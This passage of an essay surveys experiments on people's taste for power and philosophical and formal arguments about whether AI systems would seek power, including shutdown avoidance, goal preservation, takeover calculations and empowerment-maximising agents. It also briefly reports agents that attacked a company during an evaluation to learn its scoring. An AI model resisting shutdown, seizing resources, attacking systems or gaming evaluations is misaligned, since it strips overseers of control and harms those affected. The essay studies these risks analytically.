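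Each participant first made ten choices about the earnings of two strangers. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave the first stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that a computer adjusted after every choice, to find the amount at which the participant had no preference between the options. Someone who cared only about the total would switch to the unequal option once the second stranger's amount passed 1,000 points. Most participants required a higher amount, and the most common switching point was 2,000.

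The researchers then matched the participant with two new strangers and showed her the two options she had found equally good. She could choose between them herself or leave the choice to somebody else. Choosing could take up to 500 points from her fixed 2,000 or add up to 500. The choice was private, so she couldn't impress anyone with it, and her only reason to give up points was that she wanted to be the one who chose.

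The researchers could not find a point of indifference for 286 people. Of the remaining 1,514, 41.4 percent were willing to give up points to choose, 18.8 percent were willing to give up points to avoid choosing, and 39.8 percent would not give up points for either. Those who wanted to choose would give up 8.2 percent of their points on average, and those who wanted to avoid it 4.7 percent. Across all 1,514, the net average was 2.5 percent in favour of choosing.

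This method fails if participants were not indifferent, because someone who slightly preferred one option had an ordinary reason to pay. About two-thirds of participants were consistent across all ten choices in the first step. This group averaged 43.9 points, compared with 49.9 for all participants, so mistakes explain little of the result.

More seriously, the experiment had no equivalent of the charity version of the Power Game. Some people might pay a few pence to choose between any two things, such as two colours of paint for a stranger's shed, and in the results they would look the same as people who like deciding strangers' earnings.

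The participants' political views give some reason to doubt this explanation, because a fondness for choosing paint should be unrelated to views on army rule. Those who would pay more to choose had a more favourable view of army rule and of strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliament, and a less favourable view of democracy. They also put less weight on equality in the first step and scored higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups.

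People who would pay to choose scored higher on an established questionnaire about the power motive, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for personality and background. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest that this is because the questionnaire mixes power as an end with power as a means. They may be right, but the payments may also measure something much narrower than what psychologists mean by a power motive.

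The experiment keeps the choice private, so it also leaves out one possible attraction of power, which is being known to have it. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes a variant of the Power Game that separates recognition from discretion and from the wish for a particular distribution of money. It also counts how often people buy power they then don't use.

### Ruling others or being left alone

Promotion usually brings authority over juniors and some freedom from one's own boss. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) investigated whether people want the authority or the freedom, using nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. Experiencing power as autonomy, or freedom from others' influence, predicted a desire for power, but experiencing it as influence over others did not. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied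 that desire.

Batson and Shaw's rule implies that these people wanted a powerful position as a means to independence, because independence alone satisfied them. But independence is also power in the broad sense, because people are better able to achieve their aims when nobody can overrule them. The studies therefore suggest that people want power over others for the sake of power over their own lives, but they do not show whether people want power over their own lives for its own sake. The studies also depend partly on people's own accounts of their experience, and wanting independence is easier to admit than enjoying giving orders.

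Inesi and colleagues argue in *Power and Choice* that power over others and freedom of choice can substitute for each other, because both give people a sense of personal control. On this view, a clerk who has no say over his hours may start strictly controlling his coworkers' access to office supplies, and would lose interest in doing so if his manager let him set his own hours.

Some experiments on decision rights also suggest that people want personal control. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux compared independence from others, power and self-reliance as possible motives in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. In her doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), Christine Meemann found that people who valued decision rights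 for themselves tended to prefer self-determination. When they stood to lose money, they also tended to prefer that others not interfere.

Surprisingly, Ferreira and colleagues found no significant desire for power, while Pikulina and Tergiman found one in about a third of their participants. The results may differ because the studies offered different kinds of power. Pikulina and Tergiman cite 2017 work by the same three economists in which people would not pay for a merely probabilistic influence on others' earnings, and their own participants would not pay for that either. Averages can also hide a taste that only some people have. If 30 percent of people would pay 10 cents to have power and another 30 percent would pay 10 cents to avoid it, the average is zero even though 60 percent have a preference.

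### A few pence and a few minutes

The sums in these experiments are small. Gomez-Martinez and Herz exchanged 1,200 points for £1, so the participants willing to pay to choose would give up about 14 pence on average, and the average across all participants was about 4 pence. Someone might spend 14 pence on a whim but never give up a week's wages for the same thing.

The power on offer was also small, a matter of dividing a few pounds between two strangers. Gomez-Martinez and Herz think their figures are probably a lower bound, because a taste for power that appears even here should be stronger where power means more. That is plausible for people who enjoy having an effect on others, but some of them might enjoy it only when little is at stake, and might not want to decide who loses a job.

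Laboratory experiments often rely on students. Gomez-Martinez and Herz sampled more widely, but only among people aged 55 or under who take part in online studies for money. None of these researchers selected people who had spent years seeking office, and such people may like power much more than the average participant. Average willingness to pay also varied widely between countries, and in Mexico it was more than three times that in the United States.

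The tasks are also too short to show that anybody has a drive, since drives, as Katsafanas describes them, last for years and become directed at new objects. An experimenter would have to follow the same people for months to see whether those who paid to set a stranger's earnings also took control in other settings, such as committees and family holidays. Keeping control is usually useful outside the laboratory, so participants may keep it out of habit even when it doesn't benefit them. If that habit has turned into a want, they now value control as an end, but the want is derived from control's usefulness and is not a basic drive.

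### Evidence for Hobbes and for Nietzsche

Hobbes made an exception to his main argument for people who take pleasure in contemplating their own power. Of the three motives, the liking for rule is closest to that pleasure. Pikulina and Tergiman's results suggest that this liking is fairly common, and that it can't be reduced to fear or greed, because B is no threat to A and A loses money. But Hobbes's conquerors risk their lives and take other people's land. Someone who pays a dollar to decide whether a stranger gets $9 or $15 may have a mild form of the same taste, and perhaps only a tiny proportion of such people would ever attack a neighbour.

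Disliking subjection fits Hobbes's main argument better, since people under someone else's power have reason to be afraid. Lammers and colleagues' findings are close to what he would expect of peaceable people, who want only enough power to be safe from interference. But Hobbes's argument from insecurity would not explain why a person might hate taking orders from a kind and competent boss who never threatened her interests.

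How far the experiments support Nietzsche depends on what he meant by power. If he meant domination, as he often seems to in *Beyond Good and Evil*, the relevant evidence is that about 36 percent of participants in the Power Game liked ruling over others. If Clark is right that he meant a desire to be effective, people's liking for choosing and for relying on themselves is more relevant, and it seems to be more common. Bartling and colleagues found that most of their participants valued the right to decide, although some may have valued it for other reasons.

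The payment experiments hardly test Reginster's reading, because setting a stranger's earnings involves no resistance to overcome. An experimenter could let people earn the right to set B's earnings by solving either an easy puzzle or a hard one. Someone who wanted only to rule would choose the easy puzzle, while someone who wanted to overcome resistance might choose the hard one. The closest evidence comes from *The Lure of Authority*, in which people with authority made extra effort, but they may only have wanted to succeed.

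Even if every participant liked power, these experiments would not show that all living things have a basic drive for it, because they involve only humans and don't reveal where the liking came from. The people who would pay to avoid choosing are a problem for the strong doctrine even as an account of human behaviour, unless Nietzsche explains them away as he might the hermit who starts eating again.

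## Why do arguments about AI catastrophe treat power as a means?

The best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume only that a machine has a goal other than power and that power would help it achieve that goal. They don't depend on whether the machine would like power, which experiments on people can't show.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Suppose that the system plans well and that its goal has no end date. It could calculate more digits if it had more computers, electricity to run them and money to buy both. It would stop calculating digits if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. A good planner can work this out, so the system tries to acquire these resources, stay switched on and keep its goal. A system whose goal was to cure malaria or fold paper cranes would have reason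 to seek much the same things. But people need electricity too, and they want to be able to switch the system off. The system's pursuit of power therefore conflicts with theirs, and if it is much more capable than they are, it may win.

This argument doesn't assume that the system enjoys power or values it for its own sake. The system wants computers only as a means, so it would trade them all for more digits, as the courier would trade her vans for certain delivery. It may still never stop seeking power, since there is always another digit to calculate. Bostrom also argues that it has reason to seek power because other agents might threaten what it has, which is similar to the reason Hobbes gave for anticipation.

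### From "basic drives" to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called his 2008 version of the argument "The Basic AI Drives". Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reports that Omohundro expected an AI system to want to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it wanted for its own sake. These are all means rather than basic drives, so the argument is closer to Hobbes than to Nietzsche's doctrine, despite its title.

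Bostrom's 2012 paper divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not want what people want. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, and so would probably pursue them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the two theses to argue, with many hedges, that the default outcome of creating a machine far more intelligent than people is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

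Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said much about power by name. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that later writers grouped most of the items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists under power. Resources, information and better reasoning all make an agent more able to achieve its goals, and it has to survive to achieve anything.

Joe Carlsmith put power at the centre of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His hypothesis is that intelligent agents who plan strategically will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. In a 2025 chapter, he argues that it will become possible to build such systems by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build ones with the right objectives than ones that only look good enough to use. He also argues that some of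 the faulty systems will seek power over people, that together they will disempower all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. In this argument, the systems seek power because it helps them achieve their faulty objectives, not because they love power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reaches the most pessimistic conclusions, makes the same point when he says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares also expect disaster from a system that pursues strange goals of its own, even if it has no wish to rule.

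### The objection from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that such fears attribute human motives to machines. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar objection in a 2019 article. They argued that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals whose rank affected how many offspring they left. A machine has no such ancestors, so they concluded that making it more intelligent will not make it domineering.

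In the instrumental argument, a machine that calculates pi would seek power as a means, just as the courier bought her second van without any urge to own vans. The objection would be strong if the claim were instead that AI systems will have a basic drive for power, since natural selection might give stags a basic drive for rank but did not shape the machine.

The two sides also share the premise that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Pinker's version is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Gallow observes that Bostrom himself uses that thesis to warn against attributing human motives to AI. Pinker infers that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate people, but Bostrom infers that it need not care about them either, and might take what they need for some unrelated purpose.

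The objection does raise a difficulty for the instrumental argument, which has to explain where the machine's long-run goal comes from. Evolution gave animals needs that return every day and offspring to provide for. A machine might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as Gallow points out before setting the possibility aside. Tarsney answers that people will choose to build systems with goals, because a system that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace human labour. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, also expect economic pressure to have this effect. Companies seem likely to build such systems, but a goal that takes a week to achieve gives a system much less reason to seek power than one that never ends.

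### A robot and two doors

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematical version of the argument. It examines whether the expectation that AI will seek power is just anthropomorphism or follows from the structure of the choices an agent faces.

Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the robot must stay for good. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can go into room B, C or D and stay there. We don't know how well each room serves the robot's goal, so we draw a value for each room independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to be the best, so going right is best in three cases out of four.

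If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, room A is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of B, C and D is worth 3/4 on average. In general, the best of *n* such rooms is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so a fourth room off the hall would raise the average to 4/5. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. The hall therefore has a power of 3/4, and room A has 1/2. They define an action as power-seeking if it leads to positions with more power than the alternative does.

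Room A could stand for being switched off. A robot with a goal drawn this way would then avoid being switched off three times out of four, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. Pac-Man, the video-game character who moves through a maze, faces a similar choice. If he turns left, he meets a ghost and the game ends, while turning right leads to thousands of possible endings. Turner and colleagues show that he should turn right for most ways of assigning rewards to the endings, even if those rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

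The theorem holds even if the values are not drawn at random. Suppose a robot values A at 10, B at 5, C at 2 and D at 0, so it goes left. Swapping the value of A with that of B, C or D gives three other goals, each of which sends the robot right. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the rooms, six put the 10 in A and 18 put it beyond the right-hand door. Turner and colleagues prove more general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Roughly, if one action opens up everything that another does, with the states relabelled, and more, then at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the first action as favour the second.

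The odds also depend on how far ahead the robot looks. If it gives weight only to the next moment, it compares room A with the hall, and each is equally likely to have the higher value. As it gives more weight to the future, the chance that going right is best rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Turner and colleagues' result about Pac-Man also applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time.

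If the robot in the example values room C most, it goes right to reach C, not to have more options, and it would still go right if B and D were blocked off. The number of rooms helps an observer who doesn't know what the robot wants predict which way it will go. So although the theorem's title refers to seeking power, the theorem describes a pattern across many possible agents, and an agent can fit that pattern without thinking about power.

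Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues note that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because an unbroken vase leaves it with more possibilities. They say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it away from others, and they describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. Their results also assume an agent that sees the whole state of its world and always makes the best choice, but learned systems rarely choose that well in complicated environments.

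In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents choose perfectly and ask only whether changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their simplest examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, steers Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise keeps him alive. Most of its settings keep him alive, even though it maximises nothing. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always steers him into the ghost, because that procedure can't be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli argue that useful systems will usually be redirectable, because people want to give one system many different tasks.

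### Counting possible goals

The mathematics is sound, but people don't choose an AI system's goals at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the number of rearranged goals that would make an agent dangerous is little guide to how likely the agent is to have one. For example, he much prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, but he would rob her if someone swapped the values he gives to those outcomes. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but the added options don't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

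He also asks what would happen if the designers replaced the state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that the system could never leave. Suppose the robot's left door led to 1,000 such states and the right door still led to three rooms. By the same count as before, going left would be best in 1,000 cases out of 1,003. Either this is a remarkably easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible system would recognize that the 1,000 states are all much the same.

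A defender of the theorem would presumably take the second option and say that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways that could matter for a goal. This is reasonable, since a system with the goal of curing malaria would get no closer to it in Dreamland than by being switched off. But we then have to know something about the system's goal before we can start counting, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

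Another reply to Thorstad is to count only the goals that are consistent with a system's training. Training rewards a system for what it does in the situations it meets, and many goals would produce the same behaviour in all of them. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce, and also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. If a system has never had the chance to resist being switched off, its training may not have determined how much it would value the outcomes that resistance makes possible. We could then rearrange the values of those outcomes without changing anything it did in training, and most rearrangements would favour staying on.

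This is better than counting every possible goal, but it still treats the goals that fit the training as equally likely. A new situation usually resembles old ones in some respects, and a system will tend to apply what it learned in the old ones. Thorstad expects the range of possible mistakes to narrow as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. A modern language model has learned from text about nearly everything, which is far more varied than the one simple game learned by the agent that collected keys.

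Thorstad considers, for example, a system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined that such a system might give everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, it refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. In an earlier version of his argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complains of a "wise fool problem": many arguments describe a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to represent and respond to the reasons against doing so.

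GPT-4o's answer is evidence that language models can recognise such reasons. It is weaker evidence about what they would do in the middle of a task, since a swindler can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. If METR is right, those agents sought unauthorised access as a means to that end. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad grants that knowing what is right and being moved by it are separate questions, but insists that those who predict disaster must argue, not assume, that AI will lack the motivation to do what is right.

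Turner himself has doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems. Reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust a system, and the system need not end up pursuing that number or whatever the designers meant it to stand for. Turner and Tadepalli already mention this in a footnote. Turner later wrote that treating reward functions as goals makes readers worse at reasoning about real systems. He also wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers. But a system that did acquire a long-run goal, by whatever route, would still have the reasons to seek power that Omohundro described.

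### Useful power and power worth seeking

Gallow accepts that power might be useful to almost any agent, but denies that this means almost any agent will pursue it. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to get it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow thinks only the second claim could support a prediction of catastrophe.

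He also warns against making the first claim true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is trivially useful. Birthday candles are useful in the same sense if getting them requires no sacrifice, yet nobody predicts that AI systems will hoard them. A system that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to acquire resources first, because that would delay the milk.

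Suppose, for example, that a system runs a greenhouse and has the goal of growing as many kilograms of tomatoes as it can in a fixed period. It grows 100 kilograms a day. It could take over the greenhouse next door, which would stop all production for ten days and then double it to 200 kilograms a day. Over 15 days, staying put yields 1,500 kilograms and the takeover yields 1,000. Over 30 days, staying put yields 3,000 and the takeover 4,000. The takeover serves the system's goal only if the period is longer than 20 days.

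Now suppose that the takeover has a 30 percent chance of failing, in which case the owners switch the system off before it grows anything more. The expected yield from a takeover over 30 days falls to 2,800, so the system does not attempt one. It has to look more than 35 days ahead before the attempt is worthwhile. If the chance of failure is 50 percent, the attempt is never worthwhile, however far ahead the system looks.

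Some reply to Gallow that acquiring power would have smaller downsides for a superintelligent system. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the system wants. His answer holds for downsides such as boredom or the disapproval of neighbours, but less so for the chance of failure, which depends mostly on how capable the system is and how well people guard against it. If a better planner could reduce the chance of failure in the greenhouse from 50 percent to 5, a takeover that made no sense before would become attractive without any change in how much the system wants tomatoes.

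The system might also care about other people. Thorstad stresses that agents have several goals. He says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world. Thorstad therefore separates the claim that many agents would pursue power from a much stronger one. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

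Whether a second goal is enough to prevent the takeover depends on how the system weighs it. Suppose the takeover is certain to succeed, but the system counts stealing a greenhouse as a loss of 5,000 kilograms of tomatoes. This penalty stops the system if its goal reaches 60 days ahead, but not if it reaches 80, because the extra tomatoes keep accumulating and the penalty doesn't. Thorstad calls this kind of fault "rapid swamping". If the system instead counts each day the neighbours are without their greenhouse as a loss of 150 kilograms, the extra 100 kilograms a day never make up for it. So a system could share our disapproval of theft and still steal, if it counts the harm only once.

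Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems with faults this severe. He allows that some faults are likely, and mentions a simulated agent that received rewards for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. But a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea also has the wrong goal, and nobody should expect it to conquer the world. This shows that a wrong goal is not enough for disaster, though it doesn't show that the worst faults are rare. People on both sides have to estimate how common those faults will be without having seen the systems in question.

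### Which kinds of power to expect

Levinstein and Rushing think much of the disagreement comes from using the word "power" for several things. One is being in a good position to achieve a particular goal despite surprises. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and the one who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of this kind of power. Another is control over resources that matter to humanity, which is the kind people worry about.

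They expect almost any agent with a distant goal to seek the first kind, but are much less sure about the second. Money is of little use to someone who wants to become a monk, and being president of the United States would get in the way of playing professional baseball. An AI system that depended on people for electricity and physical work might do better by trading with them than by trying to overpower them. But it might also see people as a threat to its survival, or need a lot of something they also need. Levinstein and Rushing's personal estimate is a 25 percent probability that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

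Gallow is more sceptical. He assumes that we know nothing about what a system wants, so he assigns it desires at random and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. He finds that the system will tend to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to prefer acts that give it more choices later. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology.

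Gallow thinks that having more choices later isn't always the same as having more power. Disempowering humanity might reduce a system's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The claim that agents tend to keep their desires is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

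Gallow recognises that random desires are an odd assumption about systems that people design and train. His method overstates the danger if designers have some success, and understates it if training regularly produces goals that need a great deal of energy or land. He concludes that we will learn more about the dangers from careful empirical work than from reasoning of this kind.

Tarsney defends the instrumental argument in part. He too considers an agent whose final goals are unknown, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any goal. But he doesn't rely on the special features of reinforcement learning in Turner and colleagues' model. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, in several senses of "power". However, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can't always tell which of its options gives it more power, and in those cases can't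 use this result to predict what it will do.

An invented case shows how this can happen. The future has 100 possible outcomes, and a system can safely choose any one of three. It could instead try to seize control, with a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, it can choose any of the 100, and if it fails, it gets one particular outcome that is not among the three. If the system cares about just one outcome, which is equally likely to be any of the 100, the attempt is better for 97 goals out of 100, because the safe choice can achieve only three of them. If each outcome instead has an even chance of being fully acceptable or worthless, the attempt is better for only about 12 percent of goals, because at least one of the safe three is acceptable seven times out of eight. The safe choice is better for about 44 percent, and the two are equally good for the rest.

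The two assumptions give opposite predictions, although neither favours any outcome in advance. Whether a 50% chance of total control gives the system more power than a guaranteed choice among three things depends on how demanding its goal is.

Tarsney argues that convergence is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If an attempt to seize control were certain to succeed, no goal would favour the safe choice, because the 100 outcomes available through control include the three available through the safe choice. A system that cared even slightly which outcome it got would then prefer control for 97 goals out of 100. But for a system with easily satisfied goals, the advantage of control could be so slight that a small drawback, or a little concern for the people it would displace, would outweigh it.

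## What would an agent do if power were its only aim?

The systems in the instrumental argument seek power for the sake of something else, such as tomatoes or the digits of pi. Researchers have built other agents whose only goal is power, or something close to it. Most of these agents move around small simulated worlds, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a powerful AI system would do. But their goals are known, because their designers wrote them as formulas.

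### Counting the places an agent can reach

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. They wanted one formula that would suit any creature or machine, so that designers would not have to invent and adjust a new goal for each case. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not because they like to be prepared, even if they have no wine to open and have never compared the lives they might lead with and without it.

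The formula is

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

Here *A* is the sequence of the agent's next *n* actions, and *S* is what its sensors register afterwards. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about *S* before the actions are known, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is the information, in bits, that the actions carry to the sensors. It depends on *p*(*a*), the probability of each sequence of actions, so the formula uses the probabilities that make it largest.

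In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Eight reachable states give 3 bits, and sixteen give 4. Random variation in where the agent ends up doesn't add to its empowerment. If a gust of wind threw the agent onto one of eight squares at random, no matter what the agent did, its empowerment would be zero.

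Suppose an agent on a large square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In one step, it can reach 5 squares from the open floor (2.32 bits) but only 3 from a corner (1.58 bits). Within two steps, it can reach 13 squares from the open floor (3.70 bits) but only 6 from a corner (2.58 bits). An agent that maximises two-step empowerment will therefore leave the corner. One square along the wall it can reach 8 squares, and one square out from there it can reach 11. It keeps going until it is at least two squares from every wall, then has no reason to move again, because no other square would give it more empowerment and it has no other goal.

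Salge and colleagues reproduce the same calculation for a ten-by-ten maze, with the agent looking five steps ahead. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most enclosed squares, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46. An agent that cannot influence anything it can perceive has zero empowerment, which they treat as equivalent to death. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids death without a separate survival instinct.

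The formula scores a position by how much an agent could affect the world from it, whether or not the agent does so. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent does not act on the probabilities that achieve the maximum. It uses them to calculate a score for each position, and then goes to the position with the highest score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies a version of the measure to a person who shares an environment with a robot, and likewise uses the maximisation to score her position, not to predict her behaviour.

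### Agents that keep their options open

Wissner-Gross and Freer published a related idea in 2013. According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), they treated every future path open to a system as equally likely and derived a "causal entropic force" that pushes the system towards states that leave more paths open. The force made a variety of simulated systems behave in ways that looked intelligent.

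Critics questioned whether the force does what Wissner-Gross and Freer claimed. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, called their claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force is zero if time passes in discrete steps and the random noise is the same everywhere. To see why, suppose a particle hops left or right at random every second. After ten seconds it has taken one of 1,024 equally likely paths, wherever it started. No starting point offers more paths than another, so the force is zero. There may be a force in continuous time, but Kappen objected that it depends on a quantity that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified.

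Their idea might have given some support to Nietzsche's suggestion that matter, too, is will to power. Salge and colleagues thought it could show how a simpler relative of empowerment arises from physics, below the level of life, but only if physicists first derived a principle about entropy production from more basic laws. Attempts to do so had failed. Even a successful derivation would show only that matter tends to move towards states with many possible futures, and a gas can do that without striving for anything.

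### Agents that use their options

An agent can also aim to use as many of its options as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call this the maximum occupancy principle. At each step the agent scores

α × *H*(action) + β × *H*(next state)

where the *H* terms measure how unpredictable its action is and how unpredictable the result is, and α and β are weights. The agent maximises the expected total of these scores over the future, multiplying the score of each later step by a further discount factor γ, which is below 1. It doesn't want food, but it needs food to keep moving.

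An agent that likes variety can behave as if it had a goal. Suppose the agent has nine possible moves, only its actions count (α = 1 and β = 0), and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Choosing evenly among nine moves scores ln 9, or about 2.2, per step, so wandering freely forever is worth 22. Now suppose the agent is hungry and has energy for only five more steps. If it wanders for those five steps and starves, it scores 9.0. If it walks straight to food that will feed it forever, it scores nothing on the way, because it has no choice about its moves, but the wandering that follows is worth 13.0 after five steps of discounting. It therefore walks straight to the food. With γ at 0.8, wandering is worth 7.4 and going to the food is worth 3.6, so the agent would wander until it starved.

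Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found this mixture of wandering and purpose in their simulations. In a world of four rooms, each with food in a corner, the occupancy agent entered every room and went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one source of food most of the time, and one that moved at random soon died. In another simulation, the agent played a mouse chased by a cat. The mouse often teased the cat and led it round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90 percent of the time.

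Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agents with empowerment maximisers. In the four rooms, the empowerment maximiser went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, it kept the pole close to upright, because from there a small push can send the pole either way. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. The researchers were testing their own principle against a rival, and their empowerment maximisers looked only five steps ahead in the rooms and three with the pole, so looking further ahead might have produced livelier behaviour. But the contrast follows partly from the formulas, since empowerment depends on where an agent could go, while occupancy depends on where it actually goes.

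Both kinds of agent can benefit from having others around. Salge and colleagues describe simulations by Philippe Capdepuy in which each agent could sense only how crowded its surroundings were. The agents gathered together, because in empty space nothing they did would change what they sensed, but they kept far enough apart to move. In other situations, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's. In one of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet. When the agent's score depended only on its own actions, the fence was open about half the time. When unpredictable results counted as much as actions, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, because a free pet made the world more varied. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would presumably free a dangerous animal for the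 same reason.

### A ticket that works once

In an invented example, three agents each have a ticket for one journey to any of eight towns. Nobody can leave these towns, and there is nothing to do in them. Each day, an agent can travel or stay at home.

One agent wants to be in Porto and uses her ticket to travel there on the first day. She gives up every option she had, because the ticket was only a means of getting there.

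The empowerment maximiser never travels. At home it can reach nine outcomes (the eight towns and staying where it is), which gives it 3.17 bits of empowerment, while in any of the towns it would have none. Salge and colleagues warn that this limits the usefulness of empowerment in AI, since an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek a goal state where it would have little.

The occupancy agent does travel, and it is equally likely to go to each town. If only its actions count and γ is 0.9, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' formula gives it a 28 percent chance of leaving on any given day. If γ is 0.99, the chance is about 5 percent, because a more patient agent has more to lose from ending its travels.

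The Porto traveller, like the courier with her vans, will give up power to get what she wants. She could, for example, trade her ticket for a lift to Porto. The empowerment maximiser would trade the ticket only for more power than the ticket provides.

Even so, the empowerment maximiser can reach a point where it has no more power to gain. In a maze of 100 connected squares, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can get from any square to any other within those steps, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits in every square and it has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings who know everything and can do anything see no differences worth acting on. Such an agent would still have reason to resist anybody who tried to wall it in, if it could foresee the wall.

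### Saving strength and discharging it

For Nietzsche, a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, whereas the empowerment maximiser saves its strength and never has to use it. It also treats resistance differently, moving away from walls because they lower its score. If Ines, the climber who chose the north face over the footpath, had been an empowerment maximiser, she would have gone up only if she had more options at the top than in the valley, and she would have taken the footpath.

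Some obstacles do attract an empowerment maximiser. Salge and colleagues report tests with a box in the middle of a grid. If the agent can push the box and see it, its empowerment is higher near the box, because moving the box lets it bring about more outcomes. If the box won't move, empowerment is lower nearby because the box is in the way. This is closer to Richardson's reading of the will to power, in which a drive grows by putting something alien to use, than to Reginster's, in which resistance is attractive in itself. But it doesn't fully match Richardson's reading either, because the agent can stay beside the box forever without pushing it.

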